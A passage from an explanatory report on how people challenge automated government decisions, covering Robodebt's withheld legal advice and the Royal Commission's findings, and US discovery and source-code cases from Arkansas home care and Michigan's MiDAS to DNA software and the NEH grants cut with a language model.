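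The Information and Privacy Commission NSW, the regulator in New South Wales, gives advice that does not depend on a register. It suggests asking who holds the information and in what form, such as a data set, an algorithm or source code. In separate guidance, it tells agencies that their searches may need technical staff and should cover test suites and variables as well as code. Otherwise, someone who asks only for "the algorithm" may receive a short description and never learn that the test results exist.

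### Seven years against three months

Civio won almost seven years after its request. The deadlines for challenging a government decision in court can be much shorter. In England and Wales, a person who wants judicial review must normally start promptly and within three months. Someone refused a Canadian visa has 60 days to apply to the Federal Court if the decision was made abroad, and 15 days if it was made in Canada.

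British agencies and US federal agencies normally have 20 working days to answer a request. A person who asks on the day she receives a decision might get a document before the deadline for challenging that decision, if the agency answers promptly and does not refuse. If she has to appeal against a refusal, the document will almost certainly arrive too late. She should start her case without waiting and try to add the evidence later, although a court need not postpone the hearing for her.

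Freedom-of-information requests work better for organisations that file them before anyone needs the answer. Lighthouse Reports used such requests to obtain lists of risk indicators from Dutch cities, which anyone investigated under a similar project could then read. Individuals can benefit from requests others have already made, so a lawyer should look for earlier disclosures before drafting a new request.

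Even then, the software may have changed. In 2018 Civio asked for the code BOSCO was running at the time, and the Supreme Court later ordered the government to hand over BOSCO's code without saying which version. Spain has since changed who qualifies for the discount, so the current program must differ from the old one. A widow whom BOSCO rejected in 2018 would need the version that ran that year, and the ministry may not have kept it.

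## Robodebt: the withheld legal advice

Civio had to sue for BOSCO's code, but Australians who challenged Robodebt had less trouble understanding its formula. From 2015 to 2019, the scheme averaged the income of current and former benefit recipients to claim debts from them. Anyone could do the arithmetic on paper, and by the end of 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had told the government why the method gave wrong answers. The critics did not know that government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that calculating debts this way might not comply with the law.

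### How averaging produced a debt

Under Australian social security law, a person's benefit depends on what she earned in each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which ran the Centrelink benefit offices. Employers reported wages to the tax office as a single total for a period of up to a year.

For years the department had treated a mismatch between the two records as a reason to look at someone's file. Its officers examined about 20,000 files a year, asking the recipient for an explanation and, if necessary, the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the department used the employer's total as the evidence. If a recipient did not explain the mismatch, or simply agreed that the total was right, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging.

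Suppose a woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefits, earning nothing. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also, as an invented rule, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

| | Real earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings | Benefit she received | Benefit the system would allow |
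|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | $2,000 | $1,000 | none | she made no claim |
| 13 fortnights on benefits | $0 | $1,000 | $500 | $50 |

The system concludes that she received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, a total of $5,850. The department also added a 10% "recovery fee", which would bring the bill to $6,435. She reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned about the same every fortnight. Before Robodebt the department had used it in cases like that, usually with the recipient's agreement. But people often claim benefits because their earnings have changed. In 2014 the department's analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff had calculated by hand. The figure comes from an official summary of a later public inquiry, released by the Department of the Prime Minister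 and Cabinet. It doesn't show how large the differences were, but officials had it before the scheme began.

### Payslips from five years earlier

Recipients had to prove the system wrong. The department's letters directed them to a website where they could dispute the employer's figures. Some of the debts went back five years, although the department's own site had told people to keep payslips for only six months. According to the inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), some employers had gone out of business or would not help, and some people did not want a former boss to learn that they had been on benefits. The department had legal powers to ask employers itself, but left this to recipients.

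Many people never answered the department's letters, and those to former recipients went to addresses that could be years out of date. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond, and the department went ahead anyway. Others logged on and confirmed that the yearly total was right, with no warning that the system would then average it. Officials had left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

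By 27 January 2017 the online system had produced debts based on averaged income for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through it. The notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients had to work out what the department had done before they could object.

### The lawyers' warning

The Department of Human Services designed and ran Robodebt, but the Department of Social Services was responsible for the legislation. In late 2014 Human Services asked Social Services about the idea. In-house lawyers at Social Services replied that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Policy staff gave similar advice.

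Officials took the advice seriously at the time, even though it used the word "may". In January 2015 a Social Services official emailed the deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, strongly advising against the proposal. Wilson later agreed that the legal advice he described was "unequivocal". In February Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, received a briefing paper that reported Social Services' advice that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison agreed that the two departments should develop the proposal and work on the legislative change.

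By 3 March a draft of the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the department would assess income and calculate payments as before. The inquiry pointed out that honest legislation would have required Parliament to change, years afterwards, the rules under which people had already received their benefits, and that the public would certainly have objected.

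Two forms of secrecy kept these papers from recipients. Legal professional privilege lets a client, including a government department, refuse to reveal confidential advice from its lawyers, and only the client can waive it. Cabinet secrecy protects papers prepared for ministers' collective decisions. Section 34 of Australia's Freedom of Information Act exempts whole categories of Cabinet document, however strong the public interest in releasing them, so an agency does not have to weigh the interests for and against disclosure in the way the Spanish Supreme Court required for BOSCO's code.

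A recipient did not need these papers to argue that averaging was unlawful, since the legislation was public. But the department told everyone that its method was lawful and long established, and she had no reason to suspect that government lawyers disagreed.

### Rulings that nobody published

A recipient could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. At its first level, members heard social security cases in private, without the department present, and the tribunal did not publish their rulings. According to Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech the judge gave while president of the tribunal, 431 first-level rulings between 2016 and 2022 questioned the legal basis for averaging. About 114 accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. (Bill Shorten, the minister responsible for government services, gave parliament the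 slightly lower figure of 424 adverse rulings, in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.)

The most important ruling came from Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal. In March 2017 he asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, but sent written submissions that left two of the questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt.

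The department did not appeal against this or any other adverse first-level ruling. An appeal would have taken the case to the tribunal's second level, which usually published its rulings. The department's lawyers had concluded that the first-level rulings contained no legal error. In May 2018 one recommendation also gave a tactical reason, that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department applied each ruling only to the person who had won it and went on averaging everyone else's income. It also did not tell tribunal members in later cases what Carney had decided, although Kyrou says its duty to litigate fairly required it to.

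Two people with identical debts could get opposite rulings from different tribunal members, and neither would learn of the other's case. The department could then say that the tribunal was divided. The official in charge of appeals had not read Carney's ruling. She told the inquiry that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Privacy is a good reason for closing these hearings, but the tribunal could have published its legal reasoning without names.

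Carney's argument reached a wider audience when he published a journal article in April 2018, after leaving the tribunal. Another tribunal member relied on the article to rule against averaging, and Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In August 2018 the firm sent a draft saying that the law did not allow the department to determine benefits by averaging tax data. Social Services paid the bill but never asked for a final version and did nothing with the draft, and the scheme continued for more than a year.

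### Justin Warren's request

Justin Warren, an information technology consultant, asked for documents about the scheme on 14 January 2017. His request, published on Right to Know, covered the business case, the process that matched tax records with benefit records, the statistical method behind the estimated debts and the specification given to programmers. The department said the request covered too many documents, so he narrowed it. The department then charged him $510 and, after he paid by money order, refused to release anything. Warren complained that it should have known the documents were secret before it took his money.

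The department had found 13 documents, totalling 287 pages, and relied mainly on the Cabinet exemption to refuse access. In November 2019 the Information Commissioner, who reviews such refusals, ruled that seven of the ten documents still in dispute were not exempt. The government appealed, and in December 2022 the tribunal ordered the release of one document, as The New Daily's *Tribunal rules robodebt documents must be kept under wraps* reported. Hearings in the inquiry into Robodebt were already under way.

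Warren appealed to the Federal Court, which set the tribunal's decision aside in *Warren v Chief Executive Officer, Services Australia* (Katzmann, McElwaine and Kennett, 2024). The agency had reopened its case with confidential evidence that contradicted the position it had taken openly on two of the documents. The tribunal and the agency could read that evidence, but Warren and his lawyers could not, and nobody told them clearly that the case against them had changed. One danger of closed review is that challengers who cannot see the evidence may not know which argument to answer.

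The judges also read the Cabinet exemption narrowly. The part in dispute protects information only if the information would itself reveal what Cabinet discussed or decided. Information isn't protected under that part merely because Cabinet discussed the same subject.

The case went back to the tribunal, and Warren eventually received all the documents with minor redactions. A 26-page set appeared online on 25 October 2024, according to North Coast Voices (2024), more than seven years after his request and four years after the scheme closed. Patrick (2024), a former senator who campaigns for open government, reports in *The price of secrecy. Labor's own $650,000 Robodebt cover-up* that the government spent about $650,000 on lawyers opposing him.

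Even if Warren's victory had come in 2017, it would not have given recipients the 2014 advice, because the ten disputed documents were draft policy proposals and estimates of costs and savings. Campaigners also requested the February 2015 briefing paper, which did mention the need for legislation, but were refused under the same exemption. In *Commissioner Holmes' Revolution*, the administrative lawyer O'Donovan (2023) argues that the refusals distorted public debate. Ministers presented averaging as the unfortunate result of people failing to respond, while the withheld papers showed that the scheme had depended on it from the start.

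### What the Ombudsman was told

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, began examining Robodebt in January 2017. Unlike Warren, he could expect departments to show him legal advice. His staff asked about the scheme's legal basis.

Social Services officials met them on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 advice. Two days later, an official asked one of the lawyers who had written that advice for a new opinion. The new opinion was that the department could use averaging "as a last resort" if a recipient had not supplied their own figures. It cited no legislation or case law for this.

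On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked in writing about the legal basis for averaging. Social Services staff drafted a reply attaching both opinions, but Wilson had the 2014 one removed. The Ombudsman's office had meanwhile received the February 2015 briefing paper from Human Services, and asked why it referred to new legislation. Social Services then supplied the 2014 advice on 1 March, but falsely claimed that Human Services had since removed the legal problem by changing the plan to let recipients correct the tax data. The plan had always included that step. The instructions given to the lawyers for the 2014 advice would have exposed the falsehood, but officials withheld them too.

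The Ombudsman therefore had the crucial document before he published his report in April 2017, but he did not question whether the scheme was lawful. The false explanation is part of the reason, but it was weak, because giving someone a chance to correct a figure doesn't make the figure evidence of a debt. Human Services also held internal legal advice that fell within his request, and its lawyers did nothing to make sure he received it. In his report, he accepted that the system's rules reflected the legislation, and ministers cited the report for years as proof that Robodebt was legal.

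He raised the question again in a draft report in early 2019. The secretary of Human Services, Renée Leon, replied that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that his comments might affect a pending court case. He took the section out. Two weeks later government lawyers advised the department that the woman suing it had good prospects of success, but Leon did not correct what she had told him.

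### Two test cases and a class action

That woman, Madeleine Masterton, had applied to the Federal Court in February 2019 for judicial review of her debt. Once the department had its lawyers' advice, it could have defended averaging in court. Instead, it recalculated her debt from other evidence, the kind of check it could have made before billing her, and reduced it to zero. It hoped this would end the case, since the court would have little reason to rule on how the department had calculated a debt that no longer existed.

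Deanna Amato sued in June 2019. That September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly matching periods. Another lawyer told the department that it had no arguable defence. The two sides settled in November, and the court declared by consent that averaged tax information could not satisfy an official that a debt existed.

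Amato got more than the campaigners who made the Home Office withdraw its visa tool, because she had a court order that other recipients could cite. But the case settled without a contested hearing, so the court did not have to examine what officials had known or when, and the government did not have to disclose its legal advice. Settling also let the government choose when to announce its change of policy. On 19 November, shortly before the Amato orders, the minister said the department would no longer raise debts solely on averaged data.

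A class action on behalf of recipients began the same day. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the claim that it had unjustly enriched itself. The government then announced refunds for everyone who had repaid an averaged debt. It returned $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. In November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, it settled the rest of the case for $112 million in compensation.

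Few recipients could sensibly have refused the settlement. A trial would have brought delay and risk, and their lawyers had not seen the evidence that officials had ignored legal warnings. In a 2021 ruling on the class action, quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, the Federal Court said that the hardship "could have been avoided had the Commonwealth paid heed to the Tribunal decisions". The court knew by then about those unpublished decisions, but the 2014 advice and the misleading of the Ombudsman had not yet become public.

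### What the Royal Commission could compel

A royal commission is a government-appointed public inquiry with legal power to demand documents and question witnesses. Labor promised one into Robodebt before it won the 2022 election, and that August the new government appointed Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, to lead it. She issued 180 notices to produce documents and 200 to give information, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses gave evidence.

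A litigant can also ask a court to order disclosure, but the government can claim privilege or end the lawsuit by paying. Neither stopped the Commission, because it had no claim to settle and the government waived privilege over selected legal advice. Holmes also read Cabinet papers, so she could compare the lawyers' 2014 warning with the proposal that went to Cabinet and the explanation that went to the Ombudsman. But many witnesses could not remember important conversations, and officials had held some meetings without minutes, so the Commission had to reconstruct much of the story from emails and briefing papers.

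Its 2023 report described "dishonesty and collusion to prevent the Scheme's lack of legal foundation coming to light". On disclosure it found, among other things, that:

- the wording of the Cabinet proposal had hidden the use of averaging and was likely to mislead ministers who did not know the background;
- Kathryn Campbell, then secretary of Human Services, had stopped an internal request for legal advice in January 2017, worried that the Ombudsman might learn that the scheme was unlawful;
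- Campbell had also decided that the consultancy PwC should not deliver a nearly finished report on the scheme's defects;
- the two departments had deceived the Ombudsman's office and so lost one of the best chances to end the scheme early.

The usual defence of privilege and Cabinet secrecy is that officials will give honest advice only if outsiders cannot read it. O'Donovan treats Robodebt as a test of that theory. The officials involved knew that the rules protected their papers, yet they still removed awkward facts from them. Holmes, who had read the ministerial briefs and Cabinet material, saw no sign of frank advice that disclosure might have discouraged. But the 2014 lawyers wrote down an unwelcome opinion, and privilege may have made that easier. An agency can in any case say which section of an act it relies on without revealing what its lawyers think. Carney asked whether averaging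 had a legal basis, and the department avoided the question.

Challengers also have less control over an inquiry like this than over any other route. Recipients got one because the government changed and the new ministers were willing to expose their predecessors. The same government kept paying lawyers to stop Warren from getting the documents he sought. The report came three years after the scheme closed, too late for anyone who had needed the advice to fight a debt.

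### The corruption findings and the later compensation

Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a separate body that investigates federal officials, in a sealed chapter of her report. The government released the chapter nearly two and a half years later, as Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reported. The Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Wilson engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman during his 2017 investigation. It made the same finding about Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, for intentionally misleading Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal.

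The investigators found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. They were Campbell, Morrison, Annette Musolino (former chief lawyer at Human Services) and Catherine Halbert (a senior official at Social Services). Holmes had also made a finding against Halbert over the Ombudsman's investigation, but the anti-corruption body had to decide whether her conduct met its own legislation's definition of corruption. It did not re-examine the scheme as a whole.

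It did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors because the admissible evidence was not enough to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. It had made its own findings on the balance of probabilities, and key admissions made during the investigation are inadmissible in a criminal trial. Special questioning powers can therefore reveal the truth about a government scheme while producing little evidence that prosecutors can use.

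Lawyers for the class action returned to court, arguing that the Royal Commission's evidence justified reopening the 2020 settlement. In September 2025 the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, announced that the government would pay a further $475 million, subject to the court's approval. That is more than four times the compensation recipients had accepted in the original settlement, when they were unaware of what officials had known.

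### Publishing rulings and algorithms

Parliament replaced the tribunal in 2024, and the new Administrative Review Tribunal opened that October. As Kyrou described the bill, the new tribunal must publish any ruling that its president thinks involves a significant conclusion of law or has significant implications for government policy. It can also order an agency to attend a hearing, and its president can send an important case to a senior panel, whose rulings other members must take into account in similar cases. Kyrou thought these powers would have brought Robodebt before the panel in 2017, though he accepted that the department could have avoided a ruling by offering to settle.

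The law also revived the Administrative Review Council, an oversight body that had lost its funding in 2015. The council is now examining how people challenge benefit decisions and has published its *Social Security Issues Paper*.

Reform of automated decisions has moved more slowly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation, under which agencies would explain their systems in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine the business rules and algorithms. It also suggested a body to audit such systems. According to Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services, the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle. The 56 do not include the Commission's closing proposal to repeal the Cabinet exemption.

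The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework for automated decisions in November 2024. From 10 December 2026, a separate amendment to the Privacy Act will require agencies and many companies to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. They will not have to publish the formula or say which law permits it.

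The measures that deal most directly with hidden legal advice operate inside government. The Commission recommended that every proposal to Cabinet say whether it needs new legislation and include any legal advice on that question. It also recommended that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says that the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. Ministers and the Ombudsman should therefore be more likely to see a warning like the one from 2014, but a recipient disputing a debt would still have no right to read it.

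## What lawyers and experts found through discovery and testing

A royal commission could make the Australian government hand over its legal advice about Robodebt. In an American civil lawsuit, the claimant's lawyers have some of that power through discovery. They can demand documents and data, send written questions, and examine witnesses under oath before the trial in a recorded session called a deposition. The federal rules also let them inspect and test things the other side holds, including software, and subpoena companies outside the lawsuit, as the New York parole applicants did with the maker of COMPAS. A deposition is often the most useful of these tools, because a witness can explain who made a spreadsheet and what happened to the results, which the spreadsheet itself doesn't show.

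### The record rule

Most challenges to US federal agencies never reach discovery. They rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside an arbitrary decision. The court reviews the "whole record", meaning everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. It must judge the decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time, so officials cannot defend it later with a new explanation. But the agency assembles the record, and courts normally presume that it is complete. A claimant who suspects that software played a part may find nothing about it in the file, as the Canadian visa applicants did.

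A challenger can ask the judge for more information. In a Massachusetts case about mass layoffs at the Education Department, excerpted by FindLaw, states, school districts and unions asked that the department complete the record and list what it was withholding, add documents on factors it was legally required to consider, and submit to discovery about which reasons officials had really adopted. Judges rarely allow discovery into officials' reasons. The Supreme Court accepted it in 2019, in a case about adding a citizenship question to the census, because the record did not reflect the agency's real reasoning.

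Bloomberg Law's *Discovery Orders to Infuse Light Into APA Challenges* (2025) predicted that judges might allow more discovery in 2026. Much of the pressure for discovery came from lawsuits over the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit that President Trump created in January 2025. Democracy Forward's *Court Orders More Discovery from the Government*, a press release from lawyers for a group of unions, says their case was the first in which a court allowed discovery into DOGE's access to federal data. The court later ordered the government to provide more sworn information.

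The federal record rule does not apply to constitutional claims against state agencies, which is probably one reason the best-documented American cases concern state tools.

### Arkansas home care

Arkansas pays for attendants to help low-income people with severe physical disabilities at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person received. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm that sorts people into groups by their assessment answers and gives everyone in a group the same number of hours. The claimants in the state-court case said this cut their hours by an average of 43%, which would reduce 56 hours a week to about 32, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The Associated Press (2018) reported that the algorithm set the hours of about 8,000 people.

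Legal Aid of Arkansas sued in state court and brought a related federal case about the state's notices. Its lawyers questioned state officials and others about the algorithm, and The Verge reported in 2018 that this exposed two mistakes. A software company had installed a version that did not account for diabetes, and an error in the coding of cerebral palsy had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Clients could not have found either mistake by checking the answers on their assessments.

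The state courts did not need these findings to rule for the claimants. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm because it had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that later that week legislators approved an emergency rule allowing the algorithm. Griffen then held the department in contempt for "willful defiance", but in April 2019 the state's Supreme Court overturned that finding 5–2, holding that the emergency rule had satisfied his order (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*). Claimants can win more easily on inadequate notice because they don't need access to the software, but an agency can undo the win by giving proper notice.

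### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. MiDAS looked for conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported, and like Robodebt, it could average a person's earnings. It sent the claimant questions, often through an online account she no longer checked. If she did not answer in time, the system could find her guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the case. She then owed the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

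Lawyers sued in federal court in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings that year. Its staff then re-examined 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement between October 2013 and August 2015, and concluded that about 93% were wrong. In another 31,206 cases, where an employee had played some part, about 44% were wrong. These figures measure how often the agency withdrew the accusation of fraud. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake.

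Agency staff could measure the error rate without the source code, by checking whether the evidence in each case file supported a finding of fraud. They could have done the same review on a few hundred cases in the system's first months. The gap between the 93% error rate in automated cases and the 44% rate in cases with human involvement suggests that human involvement helped, but the automated cases were probably also the ones in which claimants had not replied. The state later settled a class action for $20 million.

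### Opening the code of two DNA programs

A criminal defendant cannot use civil discovery, so to inspect software he usually has to persuade the judge that his defence depends on it. Two defendants persuaded judges to let them inspect programs that analyse mixtures of several people's DNA. Such a program calculates how many times more likely the DNA evidence would be if the defendant had contributed to the mixture than if he had not, and a jury may hear a figure in the thousands.

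In 2016, the federal judge in *United States v. Johnson* ordered New York City's medical examiner to give the defence the code of its program, FST. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, compared the code with the method the laboratory had described and found an undocumented step that left out part of the DNA profile. A protective order at first kept the code secret. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica persuaded the judge to lift the order and published the code, so defence lawyers in other cases could have their own experts check it.

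Corey Pickett, a defendant in New Jersey, faced evidence from TrueAllele, a privately owned program. His public defenders asked for its code so an expert could examine it before the court decided whether the jury could hear the results. Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled to Source Code* reports that the two sides could not agree on any form of examination or the terms of a protective order. The trial judge refused the request.

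The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed that decision in February 2021 in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett*. It told the trial court to order disclosure under a suitable protective order, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Jersey Appeals Court Rules That Defendant Can Review the Proprietary DNA* (2021). The judges pointed to errors found in other programs and wrote that software "is not immune from error", as quoted in Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*. Pickett had shown a specific need because his expert could explain what he would look for and why the published studies of TrueAllele would not reveal it.

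The ruling did not settle the terms of the inspection. According to a later court document published by Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, Pickett's lawyers had proposed a protective order after negotiating with the prosecution for some time. A brief asking the state's Supreme Court to reject the ruling argued that the appeal judges had ignored numerous validation studies. No findings from a review of the code appear to have become public. Pickett therefore gives later defendants a strong argument for access but, unlike FST, no known defect to cite.

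### ChatGPT and the cancelled humanities grants

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. The cancellation letters said the grants no longer served the agency's priorities, but did not mention software.

Three scholarly societies sued on 1 May, and the Authors Guild and seven grant recipients sued soon afterwards. The societies' complaint in *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* (2025) cited accounts from current or former staff that two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, had used AI searches to select grants. These accounts raised the question of AI use but did not show what the searches were.

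None of the 27 documents in the government's official record explained how officials had chosen the grants or mentioned any AI tool. In December Judge Colleen McMahon found the record incomplete and ordered the government to search the files of DOGE and of the agency that employed the two men, including messages on any app. She also required four depositions by 30 January and said she would not extend the deadlines (McMahon (2025), in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*).

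The government still withheld some documents as privileged, and McMahon ordered it to produce some of them. When the claimants complained in February that the government had missed her deadline, she wrote, "Produce the documents now" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*). It eventually produced about 3,700 more documents.

The discovery materials included the spreadsheet Fox had used. NEH staff had already rated grants made under President Biden for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Fox put the short descriptions of 1,162 grants that staff had marked "N/A" through a language model, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *ACLS AHA MLA Lawsuit Discovery Materials* (2026). He did not consult the applications.

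Fox's standard prompt began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" It asked for a factual answer of under 120 characters, starting with yes or no. The prompt in another tab asked the model to answer "from the perspective of someone looking to identify DEI grants". The phrase "relate at all" covers even a slight connection, and the other wording reveals what the user hopes to find. Fox did not define DEI in either prompt, and he testified that he did not know how the model understood the term. The American Historical Association (2026), one of the claimants, published the transcript.

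McMahon (2026) describes some of the results in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The model answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and its explanation ended with "#DEI" but did not identify the connection. It also answered yes for a project to recover ancient Jewish writings and for one to digitise books with movable flaps. The cancellation letters carried the name of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, who had not known that Fox used the model. He agreed at his deposition that some of its reasons made no sense.

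Fox gave a different account of the model's importance, saying he had read every description himself, edited every explanation, and used the model only to pull out key phrases for McDonald. The claim can be tested by comparing the spreadsheet of the model's answers with the spreadsheet of explanations that went to McDonald. McMahon found that Fox had incorporated the model's answers into the final lists.

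The lists marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 of the grants made under Biden. McDonald had asked Fox to spare grants wherever the spreadsheet's explanation showed no link to DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. A "no" from the model therefore did little to protect a grant. The prompts are good evidence that officials justified the cancellations carelessly, but they may not explain why any particular grant was cancelled.

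### What discovery changed in the ruling

McMahon ruled for the claimants in May 2026. She held that the cancellations had violated freedom of speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. In July 2025, before discovery, she had found that the free-speech claim was likely to succeed, but that the claimants had not shown that they would probably win on the question of DOGE's authority.

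Emails and testimony provided evidence against the government's argument that DOGE had only advised the agency. McDonald had written to Fox that "it's your decision" whether to continue funding. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had rejected McDonald's recommendation, and other NEH officials had told grant recipients that DOGE cancelled their awards. A claimant with only the original 27 documents would have found the government's argument very hard to answer.

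The prompts mattered more to the discrimination claims. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* quotes a passage in which McMahon wrote that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that using it did not excuse unconstitutional conduct. Officials therefore cannot avoid responsibility for a discriminatory selection by saying that the model made it.

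The claimants also published the evidence, including videos of the depositions on YouTube. The government asked McMahon to have the videos taken down. She first ordered the claimants to withdraw them, then allowed them back up in March 2026, reasoning that they showed public officials doing public work and that the government had not identified a specific, serious injury. Anyone preparing a similar case can read the prompts and watch Fox answer questions about them, whereas the COMPAS formulas stayed with a few lawyers and one expert.

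### Evidence for a language model

Source code reveals little about software that learns from data, so it would have been almost useless to the NEH claimants. A language model has billions of weights, and nobody can find its definition of DEI by reading them. Its answers depend on the prompt, the description that follows it, the model version and settings such as the amount of randomness allowed.

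The claimants obtained the prompts and answers because Fox worked in a spreadsheet that kept them side by side. If he had pasted each description into a chat window and deleted the conversation, they might have had only his recollection. Other evidence disappeared. McDonald testified that he had set messages on the app Signal to delete themselves after "a matter of days", and the claimants asked the court to penalise the government for failing to preserve such messages.

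It is less clear which model Fox used. When asked, he answered "OpenAI" and said it was one of the company's models running inside Excel, not ChatGPT itself. McMahon and the claimants called it ChatGPT. The difference did not matter for McMahon's purposes, because she had the model's actual answers. But an expert who wanted to rerun the prompts would need the exact version, which may no longer be available.

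If the expert has that version, she could submit the plastics description 20 times. If the model answers yes every time, the result at least reflects something stable in how it processes the description. If it answers yes 11 times, the grant's label was close to random. She could also change one detail at a time. One cancelled grant funded a book on American women in Paris, so she could replace "women" with "men" and see whether the answer changed. Replacing "relate at all" in the prompt with "mainly concern" would show how much the prompt's wording contributed.

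Tests like these could have checked McMahon's suggestion that the model might have supplied reasons only because it inferred that the user wanted them. Her ruling did not depend on this possibility. By testing a newer version, the expert could still show that such prompts produce unreliable answers, but not what answers the model would have produced in March 2025.

A challenger facing a decision made with a chatbot should therefore ask for:

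- every version of the prompt, including any standing instructions that the product adds automatically;
- the exact text submitted about her case;
- all the answers, including any that officials discarded or edited;
- the model's name, version and settings, and the date of use;
- messages showing who read the answers and what they did with them.

### How much came from code

| Case | Material examined | What it revealed |
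|---|---|---|
| Arkansas home care | Testimony about the algorithm and its installation | Diabetes left out and cerebral palsy wrongly coded |
| MiDAS | The agency's own case files | About 93% of fully automatic fraud findings wrong |
| FST | Source code | An undocumented step that dropped DNA data |
| Pickett | Source code ordered, terms still in dispute | No published finding |
| NEH grants | Prompts, answers, emails and depositions | How officials labelled the grants, and who decided |

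Of these five cases, only FST produced a published finding that came from reading code. Code was not decisive in Idaho or Houston, and the New York parole applicants obtained weights and norm data rather than code. Most of what the public knows about faulty government software in the United States therefore comes from inputs, rules, results and testimony.

Source code is harder to get than a tool's rules or past results. Courts have refused to order disclosure of TrueAllele's code in most cases where someone requested it, so nobody knows how many defects code reviews would find. The FST review shows that such reviews can find mistakes that don't appear in the documentation. But a claimant with limited money will usually learn more from the rules and a sample of past results than from the code, particularly if the tool is a simple scoring formula.

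### The cases that get this far

Few of the costs are public, apart from the roughly $400,000 in legal fees awarded in the Idaho case. The NEH claimants had two legal teams, and it took them a year, several disputes over documents and four depositions to reach a judgment. The Idaho and NEH cases each concerned more than a thousand people, so the claimants could share the expense. Legal aid lawyers brought the Arkansas case and public defenders represented Pickett, so access does not always require a wealthy client. It does require an office willing to spend years on one piece of software. Suitable experts are also scarce. Pickett's lawyers proposed Adams, who had reviewed FST, to review TrueAllele as well.

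The known cases are a poor guide to how often government software fails. Lawyers challenge a tool when many clients complain about it or when the first documents look bad, and a lawsuit in which the experts find nothing wrong attracts little attention. The 93% error rate in Michigan covers one set of automatic findings, and a typical system may be much more accurate. Bad tools can also escape notice if each person loses too little to justify a lawsuit. Someone who loses two hours of care a week may have as good a case as the people in Arkansas but is unlikely to find a lawyer who will depose the programmer.

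## Court-appointed technical experts

Someone who can't afford an expert can ask the judge to appoint one. An appointed expert works for the court, so a company has less reason to complain that the challenger picked a hostile critic, as Northpointe complained about Cynthia Rudin. The expert can also help during closed review, when a judge reads secret material that the judge may not understand. American judges have had the power to appoint experts for decades but have seldom used it.

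### Witnesses, advisers and masters

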